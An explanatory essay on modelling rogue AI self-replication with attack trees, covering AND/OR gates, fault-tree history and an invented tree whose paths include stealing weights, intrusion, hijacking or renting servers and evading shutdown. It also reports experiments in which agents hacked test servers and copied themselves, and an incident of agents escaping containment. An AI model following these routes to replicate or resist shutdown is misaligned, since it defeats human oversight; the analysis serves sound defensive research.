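# Attack trees with AND and OR nodes as a model of how AI systems could replicate outside human control

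## Rogue replication and the idea of an attack tree

Rogue replication occurs when an AI agent makes working copies of itself and keeps them running without the consent of whoever is responsible for it. An attack tree is a diagram from computer security that breaks an attacker's goal into steps and shows which steps the attacker needs together and which can replace one another. In an attack tree for rogue replication, the goal at the top is a population of self-copying agents outside anyone's control, and the steps below it are the things an agent would have to obtain or do to get there.

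An agent here means an AI model together with the software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running a program, reading the output and deciding what to run next. The model itself is a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has that file and suitable computers can run it. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model cannot normally read its own weights, but that an agent with access to files could copy the weights file and start a second instance. The copying itself is therefore a fairly ordinary computing task. Most of the difficulty lies in getting access to the file, finding machines that can run it, and keeping control of those machines once somebody objects.

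### Copies, worms and rogue agents

Copies of AI models are common, and almost none are rogue. A company with a popular chatbot runs the same weights on many machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it on a rented server. In both cases, a person wanted the copy and can turn it off.

Replication is therefore rogue when it happens without consent, which is a slightly different criterion from the one some researchers use. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent putting a complete working replica of itself (weights, code and the software environment it runs in) onto other machines without human supervision. Suppose an operator tells an agent to keep a busy service available, and overnight the agent starts two more copies of itself to handle the load. Nobody supervised the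 copying, but whether it was rogue depends on what the operator had agreed to, and instructions are often vague enough that the operator might not know either.

Computer worms also spread without permission, and have done so for decades. An ordinary worm carries fixed code that exploits weaknesses its author chose in advance, so it fails on machines that lack them. An AI agent can examine an unfamiliar machine and work out an attack on the spot. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways AI self-replication could begin. People might deliberately release a self-replicating agent, which amounts to an AI worm, or an agent might start replicating on its own initiative. Only the second fits the strict definition of rogue replication, since a person who releases an AI worm wants it to spread. The steps are much the same,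 though, so evidence about AI worms is also evidence about rogue agents. According to Air and colleagues, the main extra difficulty for a leading model acting alone is that it would have to get its own weights out of its developer's control or recreate them, and might then need more hardware, and more specialised hardware, than a small model does.

Replication matters because it can make an AI system harder to shut down. A developer can shut down a single agent that runs only on the developer's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists replication among the abilities that would let an AI system keep operating despite attempts to stop it. According to Air and colleagues, defenders cannot contain a spreading agent at any single point and have to disable every copy.

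### The list from 2023

The idea has a fairly exact origin. In 2023 Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation". They worked in the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit; the team later became the separate organisation METR. They called an AI system capable of autonomous replication and adaptation to the extent that it could do all of four things by itself:

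- make money
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and adopt another

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left stealing the weights off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if the weights had already leaked and an agent had no need to steal them.

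The team, then called ARC Evals, gave its motive when it announced the report, writing that the damage from a robust form of this ability might be hard to predict, control or even put an upper limit on. Testers can find out what one copy of a model does in an afternoon, but they can say much less about the scenario Kinniment and colleagues described, with thousands or millions of copies that have years of running time and spend their earnings on more copies.

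The team built four agents from GPT-4 and an early version of Claude and gave them twelve tasks, the easiest of which was to find a password in a set of files. The agents completed only the easiest few, and the team judged them far from being able to replicate in the wild. Those findings are now out of date. By May 2026 agents were completing the whole sequence, including the break-in, against weakly defended test servers that Air and colleagues had set up. The concept is still in use. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) places it beside OpenAI's "model autonomy" and Google DeepMind's "self-proliferation", and finds self-replication listed as a core ability in every version.

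More recently, *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) restated the idea, describing an agent that acts without human oversight, pays for its own operation, moves or copies itself between machines and adapts when conditions change. The paper makes clear that agents do not operate this way today. Today's agents have a sponsor, a person or company that supplies the accounts, computers and means of payment, and can shut the agent down by withdrawing them. A rogue agent would have to do without a sponsor. It would broadly need its weights and the software around them, computers to run on, money to pay for those computers or a way to use them without paying, and a way to keep operating once people start looking for it.

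### Schneier's safe

That is a list, and a list is a flat thing. Security engineers had long faced the same awkwardness with burglars and hackers, and the best-known answer is an article for programmers by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, asked how someone might open a locked safe, and arranged the answers roughly like this:

- **Open the safe** (OR)
  - Pick the lock
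  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe badly, so that it opens easily later
  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find it written down
    - Get it from the owner (OR)
      - Bribe the owner
      - Threaten or blackmail the owner
      - Eavesdrop (AND)
        - Listen to the owner's conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination

The goal at the top is the root. A step that the analyst does not break down further, such as picking the lock, is a leaf. How far to break steps down is a matter of judgement; a seller of cutting equipment would presumably divide "cut the safe open" into smaller steps. The entries between the root and the leaves are subgoals, and each is either an OR node or an AND node. The attacker reaches an OR node by reaching any one of its children, the entries directly beneath it, and an AND node only by reaching all of them. Eavesdropping is the AND node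 here, because the attacker must both listen to the owner and get the owner to say the combination aloud.

The next step is to give every leaf a value. Schneier began with the simplest values, possible and impossible, and used them to work out the value of each node above. An OR node is possible if at least one child is possible, and an AND node is possible only if every child is. Suppose the burglar can listen in but can't get the owner to say the combination. "Eavesdrop" requires both, so it is impossible. Suppose that threats and blackmail are impossible too, but that the owner would take a bribe. "Get it from the owner" is an OR node, so it is possible, which makes "learn the combination" and the root possible as well. In Schneier's example, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. He warns readers that the values are invented, but the procedure would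 be the same with researched ones. Leaves can also have other values, such as the price of a step or whether it needs special equipment.

A defender can use the same tree to work out what to block. To block an OR node, the defender has to block every child. Making the owner unbribable does not protect this safe, for example, because the burglar can still cut it open. An AND node is much easier to block because the defender needs to block only one child.

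Schneier adds that a tree is of little use without some knowledge of the attacker. Organised criminals can afford expensive attacks, while bored graduate students will usually stop short of bribery and blackmail, so different parts of the same tree matter for each. The parts that matter also differ between AI agents. The leaf "obtain the weights" is hardly an obstacle for an agent that runs on an open-weight model, since anyone can download the weights, but it could be the hardest leaf in the tree for an agent whose weights never leave a developer's servers.

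### Faults that happen and attackers who choose

The diagram is older than computer security. Engineers at Boeing credit Bell Telephone Laboratories with conceiving the fault tree in 1962, and Boeing then applied it to the Minuteman nuclear missile. A fault tree has the same form as an attack tree, with an unwanted event at the root and failures as the leaves. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), an early Apollo estimate of the probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back was unacceptably low, and NASA then avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The same handbook dates the nuclear industry's use of probabilistic risk assessment from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, although the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had offered its staff a course on system safety since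 1975. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote *Fault Tree Handbook* as the textbook for that course.

Security specialists adopted the diagram in the 1990s. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), the first was Weiss, also of Bell Laboratories, whose 1991 "threat logic tree" showed how an intruder might gain administrator privileges on a Unix computer. Amoroso proposed something similar in 1994. Salter and colleagues first used the name "attack tree" in 1998, a year before the article that usually gets the credit.

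Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga (2021), in *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*, find that attack trees and fault trees are alike in structure but that analysts calculate different things from them. This difference comes from what the leaves represent. The leaves of a fault tree are things that go wrong, such as a broken part, a software bug or an operator's mistake, and people appear only as a source of errors. Attack trees, according to *RIoTS* (2019), a study of supply-chain risks in internet-connected devices, deal instead with the malicious and intentional activity of an attacker. An attacker can respond to obstacles, as when a burglar tries the window because the door is locked, whereas one pump working does not make another break down.

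*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) describes the different meanings an OR node usually has in fault trees and attack trees. In a fault tree, the node's probability is the chance that at least one of its children happens, so every child adds to it. In an attack tree, the node takes the value of its most promising child, on the assumption that the attacker will pick that one.

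An AI agent belongs on the attacker's side of this division because it selects among routes, and the tree applies whatever the agent's motive. "Malicious" may be the wrong word for it, since an agent might copy itself simply because that helps with some task.

### When a missing step stops the agent

Leaving out the AND and OR marks can make it impossible to tell which defenses would stop an attack. Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*, gives the example of an outline headed "attack voting equipment", with two entries, "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access". Knowledge can come from an insider or from the components, and access can come through the equipment vendor or through illegal entry. The outline alone does not show whether the attacker has to do all of this or only one part of it. Shostack means that the attacker needs both knowledge and access, and can get each in either of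 two ways. An election office that blocks both routes to access therefore stops the attack, however much the attacker knows about the machines. If knowledge and access were alternatives, blocking access would not stop the attack, because knowledge alone would be enough.

The four abilities from 2023 are less ambiguous, since Kinniment and colleagues wrote that a system must have all of them. In an attack tree, they form one AND node with four children, so an agent that cannot make money falls short of the threshold, however good it is at everything else. ARC Evals similarly chose its twelve tasks so that an agent unable to do almost all of them would be unlikely to qualify. Taking reassurance from a missing ability was safe enough in 2023, because the agents failed at most of what they tried, but it becomes less reliable for an agent that is good at three of the four.

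Money matters to a replicating agent mainly because computers cost money. An agent does not have to pay for machines that it has taken over or that a sympathiser has lent it, and the second item in the 2023 list allows for this with the words "or other resources". For the narrower goal of rogue replication, then, earning money seems to be part of one route to computers, beneath an OR node, and an agent that cannot earn may still have other routes. If payment companies managed to block every purchase by an agent with no accountable owner, they would close only that route, whereas keeping such agents off every suitable machine would stop replication, because no copy runs without a computer. A plain list of requirements does not show this difference, since "money" and "computers" are just separate entries in it.

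## Drawing a replication tree: the goal, the steps and the choice of AND or OR

An analyst draws an attack tree from the top down, starting with the root, which states the goal. The wording of the root determines most of the tree. "Rogue replication" is too loose to serve as a root because it covers several outcomes, and an agent would need different steps to reach each one. It could mean that one copy ran once on a machine where nobody wanted it, that one copy earned enough to cover its costs for thirty days, or that a population of copies survived while people kept removing some of them.

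### Choosing the root

To run one copy once, an agent needs a model and a computer to run it on, perhaps for only a few minutes. This costs little. Air and colleagues put the rental price of a processor large enough for the smaller models they tested at $1 to $2 an hour. Renting the same processor for thirty days costs roughly $700 to $1,400, so an agent that rents needs an income or savings, and it must also go the whole month without being shut down. For a population to last, the copies must also make further copies at least as fast as people remove them.

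Small changes in the root's wording matter too. If the root is that a copy "pays its way", the copy must earn money, so an agent that survives on hijacked machines instead never reaches the goal, however long it runs. That agent could reach the goal if the root were that a copy "sustains itself".

Published tests use different goals, which makes their success rates hard to compare. Air and colleagues counted a replication as successful once the new copy answered a request. In separate runs with a stricter criterion, the copy also had to launch an agent against the next machine. The largest open-weight model they tested met the first criterion in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, and the stricter one in 2 of 32. An experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* is a little closer to the thirty-day goal, because an automated process keeps scaling services down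 to reclaim the machines. The chain of copies that Air and colleagues ran across four machines lasted 2 hours and 41 minutes before they stopped it, far short of a month.

The root must also define what counts as a copy. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* contrasts an agent that carries its full weights to the new machine with a worm that queries a model hosted elsewhere. The worm needs no weights, so its tree has no branch for them. Instead, it needs continued access to someone else's model, which the host can cut off.

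Mantel and Probst (2019) argue that a single attacker goal allows several sensible criteria for success, so even a carefully worded root leaves some choices to the analyst. If the root includes "thirty days", for example, the analyst has to decide whether a day's interruption restarts the count and whether a copy that moves to a second machine is still the same copy.

### A small invented tree

The tree below is a made-up example, small enough to work through by hand. Its goal is for one copy of an AI system to sustain itself for thirty days.

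- **One copy sustains itself for thirty days** (AND)
  - Get a model to run (OR)
    - Take the agent's own weights (AND)
      - Intrusion
      - Copying the weights out
    - A good enough open-weight model
  - Get computers (OR)
    - Pay for them (AND)
      - Earnings
      - Rented servers
    - Intrusion
  - Staying in operation

"Intrusion" means getting into computer systems the agent has no permission to use. "Staying in operation" covers everything that has to go right for the copy to avoid being shut down within the thirty days.

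Intrusion appears in two branches because an agent might break into its developer's servers to reach its own weights, and into somebody else's servers to have a place to run. A leaf that serves more than one branch is called a shared leaf. Drawing intrusion as one leaf assumes that an agent able to do one of these can also do the other. This is doubtful, since a developer presumably guards the weights of its best model more closely than most companies guard an ordinary server. An analyst who cared about the difference would draw two leaves. The example keeps one to show, in a small tree, how a shared leaf affects both the routes through the tree and the probability calculations.

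The open-weight leaf also requires a judgement about what counts as replication if the agent cannot access its own weights. The agent can then only pass its instructions and notes to a different model. Air and colleagues tested something similar with Claude and GPT models, which could not transfer their own weights and installed an open-weight model called Qwen instead. This is not replication if "copies of itself" is taken strictly, but it counts in the invented tree, on the view that the people trying to shut the agent down would face much the same problem.

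### Testing each node

To choose between AND and OR for a node, the analyst can suppose that one of its children is impossible and that the agent succeeds at everything else. If the agent could still reach the node, that child is one of several alternatives and the node is an OR. Otherwise, the child is a requirement and the node is an AND.

In the example, an agent that has a model and computers but cannot stay in operation will not last thirty days, so staying in operation is a requirement. "Get computers" is an OR node because an agent that earns no money may still be able to break into computers.

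The answers can also be mixed, which is a sign that the tree is missing a level. Suppose an analyst put all six different leaves directly beneath the root. Removing "staying in operation" would make the goal unreachable, but removing "earnings" would not, so neither AND nor OR would be right for the whole list. The missing level includes "get computers", a subgoal that earnings, rented servers and intrusion all serve.

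The analyst then needs to check each AND node for gaps by assuming that all its children are in place and asking whether the agent has reached the node. An agent that has money and can find servers on the market still has no computers if the rental company requires proof of identity and the agent has none. Either "rented servers" has to include being accepted as a customer, or the node needs a third child for that step.

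### What a leaf can hide

Leaving a step as a leaf can hide a gate, sometimes an OR between different ways of completing the step. Air and colleagues tracked each run through a fixed sequence of eight milestones, including finding the model's files on the machine where the agent started and copying them to the target. In most successful runs, the agent copied those files. In some, it found that the same model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, without anyone having suggested this. A defender who treated "copy the weights across" as a single step and blocked large transfers out of the first machine would have stopped only some of the copies.

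The same experiment contains another hidden alternative. Its milestones put logging in to the target before gaining full control of it, but in the second stage of one chain, 90 runs logged in and 107 gained full control, a success rate of 119% for that step. This happened because a weakness in that server let an agent run commands on it directly, without logging in. A success rate above 100% is a fairly reliable sign that someone has drawn an OR as an AND.

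The opposite mistake is to hide a joint requirement inside a single leaf. Getting a computer by "intrusion" takes more than breaking in. The machine must also have processors with enough memory to run the model and enough disk space for the weights, which came to about 119 gigabytes for the largest model that Air and colleagues copied. Only a small share of servers reachable from the internet have suitable processors. The agent must also find one of these servers, whereas in the experiments the researchers supplied the address. Air and colleagues think that finding servers that are suitable, reachable and weakly defended is probably the main bottleneck for replication outside the laboratory. A more careful tree would replace the second "intrusion" with an AND node. The invented tree keeps it as one leaf, so any value given to that leaf has to cover the search and the hardware as well as the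 break-in.

A hidden alternative makes a defense look better than it is, because the agent has a way around it that the tree does not include. A hidden requirement makes the attack look easier than it is.

### Actions, abilities and facts

The leaves of the invented tree are of different kinds. Copying the weights out is an action. "A good enough open-weight model" is a fact about the world, which an agent can use but did not help create. The four items on the 2023 list from Kinniment and colleagues, such as being able to make money, are abilities. These kinds are easy to mix in a diagram that still looks sensible, but evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

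Air and colleagues distinguish propensity, whether an AI system tries to replicate, from capability, whether it succeeds if it tries. They instructed their agents to replicate, so their experiments measured capability. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw capability on its replication tests rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but observed no spontaneous attempts. Using the 60% as the value of an action in an attack tree would mean assuming that the agent always tries. That assumption is, in effect, already built into the tree, because its root is a goal that the attacker already has.

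Other people control the leaves that are facts about the world. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 22 reports of incidents in which agents went beyond their approved limits. In 20 of them, the environment allowed the agent's out-of-scope action to take effect. The agent's persistence mattered, but so did a permission or an opening that somebody had left in place. Such facts can change without the agent doing anything, making replication easier or harder. An administrator can close an opening quickly, but a developer who has published a model's weights cannot realistically take them back from everyone who has downloaded them.

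An analyst can word a leaf as an action wherever the agent has to do something, and let the leaf's value depend on the agent's ability and the relevant facts. For example, an intrusion succeeds if the agent attempts it, is skilled enough, and finds a vulnerable machine. If the analyst wants to study one of these conditions separately, perhaps because a defender could change it, that condition can be its own leaf under an AND node.

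### ASI-PATH and its gates

Fault trees for AI predate the current agents. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2017) drew one for a much larger event than replication, a global catastrophe caused by an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In the scenario for their model, ASI-PATH, people build a "seed AI" that improves itself repeatedly until it is superintelligent. It then gains enough of an advantage over humanity to dominate the world and uses that advantage disastrously.

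The top gate is an AND with two branches: the AI gains the advantage, and its actions are unsafe. Each branch is another AND, with three conditions. For the AI to gain the advantage,

- superintelligence has to be possible by this route
- somebody has to build a seed AI
- containment has to fail.

For its actions to be unsafe,

- human attempts to give it safe goals have to fail
- the AI must not make its own goals safe
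- nothing must deter it.

Catastrophe requires all six, so in principle people could prevent it by blocking any one of them, but a safeguard such as containment would have to work for every such system that anyone builds. The lower levels of the tree include alternatives. For example, the seed AI might have a new design or might be an emulation of a human brain. Emulation in turn requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model.

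Barrett and Baum define containment broadly, as anything that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive advantage. It includes limits on self-improvement, which would stop the AI from becoming superintelligent, and measures to hold an existing superintelligence. They first write that containment fails if the limits fail "or" if those measures fail, but then restate this as a superintelligence arising "and" going uncontained.

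Removing one child at a time shows which gate is right. If the limits on self-improvement hold, no superintelligence arises and nothing gains a decisive advantage. If those limits fail but the second safeguard holds, the superintelligence exists but is contained. Catastrophe therefore requires both safeguards to fail, so the gate is an AND, and people need only one of the two to work. With an OR, they would need both. The gates are easy to confuse when nodes describe the failure of safeguards, because "either safeguard is enough" to prevent catastrophe means "both must fail" to cause it.

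Elsewhere, Barrett and Baum labelled two nodes "AND/OR?" because they did not know which gate to use. Both nodes are about making the AI's goals safe. One of them joins measures built into the seed AI with measures taken while it improves itself. The gate is an AND if either kind of measure would be enough alone, since both would have to fail, and an OR if both kinds are needed, since one failure would be enough. Barrett and Baum suggest running the model with every combination of gates, perhaps with a probability for each. The same approach seems useful for replication. For instance, it is unclear whether a copy that hides well would also have to spread to several machines to last thirty days, so an analyst could reasonably mark that node as undecided.

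ASI-PATH uses only the values true and false. It mentions replication in a remark about one type of seed AI, which might take over networked systems and copy itself on the way to superintelligence, but it does not give replication its own branch.

### MATRA and the booking platform

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies attack trees to the more everyday problem of a business that has given an AI agent access to its email and data and wants to know what could go wrong. The analyst first maps the system, including how data moves through it and where outsiders can reach it. The owner then rates how much harm would follow if each asset were disclosed, altered or unavailable, and the serious cases become the roots of trees. Next, the analyst divides each root into objectives that an attacker must all achieve, lists techniques for each objective, and identifies the openings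 in this system where each technique might work. Finally, the analyst rates each opening low, moderate or high. An objective takes the rating of its easiest opening, and the root takes the rating of its hardest objective.

Fixing the levels this way nearly settles the choice of gate, because objectives are always joined by AND and everything beneath them by OR. It also limits what the analyst can draw. In the invented replication tree, taking the agent's own weights is one of two ways to get a model, and it requires two steps together. MATRA's levels don't allow an AND beneath an OR, so the analyst would have to combine both steps into a single opening, which would again hide the requirement that both succeed.

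The case study concerns OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent. Van hamme and colleagues imagine a developer who runs a small booking platform alone and lets the agent answer customer emails and query the customer database. A malicious customer who wants other customers' records has two objectives, to make the agent follow instructions planted in an email and to get the records out. A standard precaution is to run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with no network connection. Here, this closed one way of getting the records out, but the agent's messaging tools ran outside the sandbox, so the risk stayed at the highest score, 9. It fell to 3 only with two more controls, which restricted whom the agent could email and cleaned up links in its replies. The first objective kept its high rating throughout because reading customers' emails is the agent's job.

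The ratings are expert judgements, and another team might have chosen different ones, but the reasoning does not depend much on the exact scores. The defender needed to block only one of the two objectives that the attacker had to achieve together, but that meant closing every alternative beneath it. Van hamme and colleagues also draw trees with no attacker. In one, the developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and the agent cancels the paid ones as well. Damage requires both a wrong instruction to the database and the power to carry it out, so the obvious control is to give the agent read-only access.

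Replication is not among the nine roots in the OpenClaw study. The agent there is mostly a tool that outsiders misuse or that makes mistakes, and it never has a goal of its own.

### Partial trees for replication

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full attack tree for rogue replication, with the gates marked from the root down to the leaves. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) criticizes a broader lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how today's AI systems could come to threaten humanity. The paper provides flowcharts for six kinds of risk, with one scenario each, but none is about replication.

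A small diagram by Air and colleagues may be the nearest thing to a replication tree. It divides self-replication into propensity and capability, capability into hacking and copying, and copying into the weights, the prompts and the software around the model. Every division is an AND node, meaning that all its parts are required. Their results include an alternative, the download from Hugging Face, which the diagram can't show because it has no OR nodes.

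*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, comes closer to having both gates, though in a sentence rather than a diagram. Its "power-seeking agent" escapes its developer by copying out its own weights, by theft of the model or by scheming, and accumulates resources such as computing power, labour and money. That is roughly an AND of ORs. The wording is too ambiguous to draw as it stands, because scheming, meaning deception about one's aims, could just as well be part of copying out the weights as an alternative to it, and it is unclear how many of the resources the agent needs.

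Quantitative models tend to leave out OR nodes. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face's own systems. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) models this type of incident as a chain of five required events, in which the agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, escapes containment, gains usable access, keeps it for long enough, and goes undetected. Ozer and colleagues explain that strong network isolation is not enough on its own because weak credentials can still provide alternative paths. This is plausible for real systems, but their model can't represent alternative paths. Since every event is required, perfect isolation would prevent all incidents in the model. Some incidents remain in the simulation because the simulated isolation is imperfect.

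*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) openly makes the same simplification. Its models treat every stage of an attack as necessary, so the analysts can multiply the probabilities of the stages together. They present this as a starting point that later work could relax. The choice is defensible for a first model of one kind of attack, but it leaves out a good part of the problem when an agent looks for another way after the first one fails.

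*Attack Tree Generator*, a small open-source tool for systems in which agents replicate, draws attack trees with AND and OR nodes and has a built-in goal called "unauthorized replication". This goal is to get around the rules that the surrounding software enforces on making replicas, which is much narrower than the goal of operating independently for a month.

### A sceptic's requirements

People who doubt that AI agents will replicate on their own often point to how much an agent would need at once. The essay *AI Replication* (Rohlf, October 2024) sets out the requirements from a security point of view. An agent needs computing power, storage, memory, and the money to obtain and operate them. Ordinary computers may not be enough, because large models need particular processors. To take machines without paying, the agent would have to find and reliably exploit weaknesses in remote systems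 that it cannot study closely. Before any of that, it has to escape its sandbox. Rohlf judged the likelihood of autonomous replication "extremely low in the short to medium term".

Rohlf allows several alternatives within what looks like one long AND. An agent could earn money from legitimate online work or from crime, and he suspects the threat of arrest would deter it less than it deters people. It might not need to buy anything, since it could take over underused machines. It could also accept less precise results in order to run on smaller hardware. He says an agent lacks the skill to exploit weaknesses in real time, which he wrote that no existing model had, "or" the reasoning to earn money and spend it on resources. His argument therefore treats getting computers as an OR node with no achievable child.

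An argument of that form fails if any closed child opens, and one has since opened. By May 2026 agents were breaking into the test servers that Air and colleagues had built, and by July agents had broken into a real company. Rohlf's point about studying distant systems still has some force, because each test server had one simple weakness and no further protection. But it now suggests only that well-defended targets are difficult to break into, and an agent looking for somewhere to run can choose its targets.

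Air and colleagues argue, by contrast, that the extra barriers facing a leading model acting alone are not fixed. Such a system might train a smaller model to imitate it, switch to a different model, or find a cheaper way to run the one it has. Each option would add a child to an OR node where a sceptic might have drawn a single hard step. They saw agents install a substitute model when told to, and saw some fetch the weights from a public source unprompted, but training an imitation is so far only a suggestion.

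Rohlf would probably draw a tree quite similar to that of Air and colleagues. Both hold that the agent needs a model and suitable processors, and both allow several ways to get the processors. They disagree mainly about which leaves an agent can reach, and experiments can partly settle that. Experiments have so far provided much less evidence about staying in operation, which the invented tree treats as a single leaf that every route requires. Rohlf attributes the decline of internet worms partly to better detection and to organised efforts to neutralise them, and the same efforts would affect a rogue copy. If a copy could last a month either by escaping notice or by moving whenever somebody found it, staying in operation would also be an OR node, and a defender would have to block both options.

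## Reading alternative routes out of the tree

To list every way through a tree, an analyst needs an exact rule for what the drawing means. Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, supplied one because attack trees had become popular before anybody had defined them precisely. In their definition, a tree stands for a set of attacks, and each attack is a collection of leaves that together reach the root. The analyst builds the set from the bottom of the tree upwards:

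- A leaf has one attack, which consists of that leaf alone.
- An OR node has all the attacks of all its children (in mathematical terms, their union).
- An AND node has one attack for every way of picking one attack from each child and joining them together.

The attacks at the root are the meaning of the whole tree. They leave out the subgoals and the order of the attacker's steps.

### From four combinations to three paths

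In the invented tree, taking the agent's own weights requires both intrusion and copying, so that node has a single attack with two leaves. "Get a model to run" is an OR node, so it has that attack and also the open-weight model. "Get computers" has two attacks as well, which are earnings with rented servers, and intrusion. Staying in operation has one. The root is an AND node, so it has 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 combinations:

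- intrusion, copying the weights out, intrusion again, staying in operation
- intrusion, copying the weights out, earnings, rented servers, staying in operation
- open-weight model, earnings, rented servers, staying in operation
- open-weight model, intrusion, staying in operation

Mauw and Oostdijk would keep all four. They let a leaf occur more than once in an attack, so an agent that steals its weights and then runs on a hijacked machine has to break in twice. In *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) instead count a leaf at most once per attack, however many branches it serves. They define the meaning of a tree as its set of minimal attacks, those that would fail if the attacker left out any step.

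A minimal attack is a path. When intrusion counts only once, the combination with two intrusions shrinks to three leaves: intrusion, copying the weights out and staying in operation. The combination that adds earnings and rented servers contains the same three leaves and two that the agent doesn't need, so it drops out. That leaves three paths:

- {intrusion, copying the weights out, staying in operation}
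- {open-weight model, earnings, rented servers, staying in operation}
- {open-weight model, intrusion, staying in operation}

The choice of definition can change which attack is cheapest. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives the example of an intruder who has to pass a turnstile and then a locked door. A forged badge costs $100 and can open either. Alternatively, the intruder can distract the guard for $30 and follow an employee through the door for $80. If one badge works twice, the cheapest attack is to forge a badge for $100. If the intruder needs a new badge each time, the cheapest attack is to distract the guard and follow the employee, for $110.

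The number of paths through the replication tree depends on whether "intrusion" means the ability to break in or a single break-in. An agent with the ability can use it on its developer's servers and again on somebody else's, so one leaf covers both break-ins and there are three paths. If each break-in is a separate piece of work, the combination that dropped out counts as a path again, because an agent that pays for servers avoids a second break-in. The rest of the example treats intrusion as an ability.

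Discarding longer routes also assumes that an extra step never harms the attack. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues call trees with this property coherent, and every tree built only from AND and OR nodes has it. For a real agent, though, each additional step can leave traces for somebody to find. The paths are also the smallest routes through the tree, and an agent may have reasons to take a longer one. For example, an agent that has stolen its weights might take the extra step of paying for servers instead of hijacking machines, because the owners of hijacked machines will want them back.

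### Two drawings with the same meaning

Analysts often group the same steps differently. Mauw and Oostdijk illustrate this with two trees for stealing a password by looking over somebody's shoulder. Both have the same three leaves, which are approaching the victim, making small talk and watching the keystrokes. One tree groups the approach and the small talk as "prepare victim", and the other groups the small talk and the watching as "collect password". Both trees contain the same single attack.

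An analyst can use two rules to turn one tree into another without changing its meaning. When an AND node has a child that is also an AND node, the merging rule lets the analyst delete the child and attach its parts directly to the parent. When an AND node has a child with alternatives, the splitting rule lets the analyst replace the AND node with two versions, one containing one of the alternatives and the other containing the rest.

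The splitting rule could separate the two ways of getting computers in the invented tree. The root would become an OR node with two children, "survive on paid servers" and "survive on hijacked machines", each requiring a model and staying in operation. The attacks would be the same four combinations, although the new tree looks like a different theory of how replication would happen. Mauw and Oostdijk proved that the rules never change a tree's set of attacks, and that any two trees with the same set can be turned into each other by applying the rules forwards or backwards.

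Two analysts who have drawn different trees can compare their lists of attacks to see whether they disagree about anything other than layout.

The lists can get long, though. A root that requires ten subgoals, each with three alternatives, has only 30 leaves but 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that finding even one smallest successful attack is NP-hard in trees with shared leaves, so no known method is fast for every large tree of this kind.

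### Five ways to close every path

Fault-tree engineers had worked with the same lists for decades under another name. They call a path a "minimal cut set", a smallest combination of failures that causes the unwanted event. Vesely and colleagues find these sets with algebra, writing a plus sign for OR and a multiplication sign for AND. With I for intrusion, C for copying the weights out, O for the open-weight model, E for earnings, R for rented servers and S for staying in operation, the invented tree is:

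S · (I·C + O) · (E·R + I)

Multiplying out the brackets gives the four combinations, which two laws reduce to three. The first law is X·X = X, so a repeated leaf counts once. The second is X + X·Y = X, so a route that contains a shorter route can be dropped.

A defender wants the opposite list, the smallest sets of leaves whose prevention closes every path. Vesely and colleagues get it by exchanging the AND and OR nodes and replacing each event with its prevention. The exchange works because a defender has to block only one child of an AND node but every child of an OR node. If each letter now means that the defender has prevented that leaf, the formula becomes:

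S + (I + C)·O + (E + R)·I

In words, the defender can stop the copy from staying in operation, close both ways of getting a model, or close both ways of getting computers. Multiplying out gives five blocking sets:

- {staying in operation}
- {intrusion, open-weight model}
- {copying the weights out, open-weight model}
- {intrusion, earnings}
- {intrusion, rented servers}

The older term "minimal path set" can mislead anyone who reads both literatures, because in *Fault Tree Handbook* it means a blocking set, not a path. The handbook's example is a reactor that gets its water through one valve and either of two pumps. The water stops if the valve closes or both pumps fail, so the cut sets are the valve alone and the two pumps together. Each path set consists of the valve and one pump, because keeping those two working is enough to keep the water flowing.

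### Leaves that nothing can replace

Staying in operation forms a blocking set by itself because it is on all three paths, so an agent that cannot do it has no route left. That makes it an attractive place for a defense, but not necessarily an easy one, since a blocking set doesn't show how hard its leaves are to prevent. The result also depends on drawing staying in operation as a single leaf rather than an OR node.

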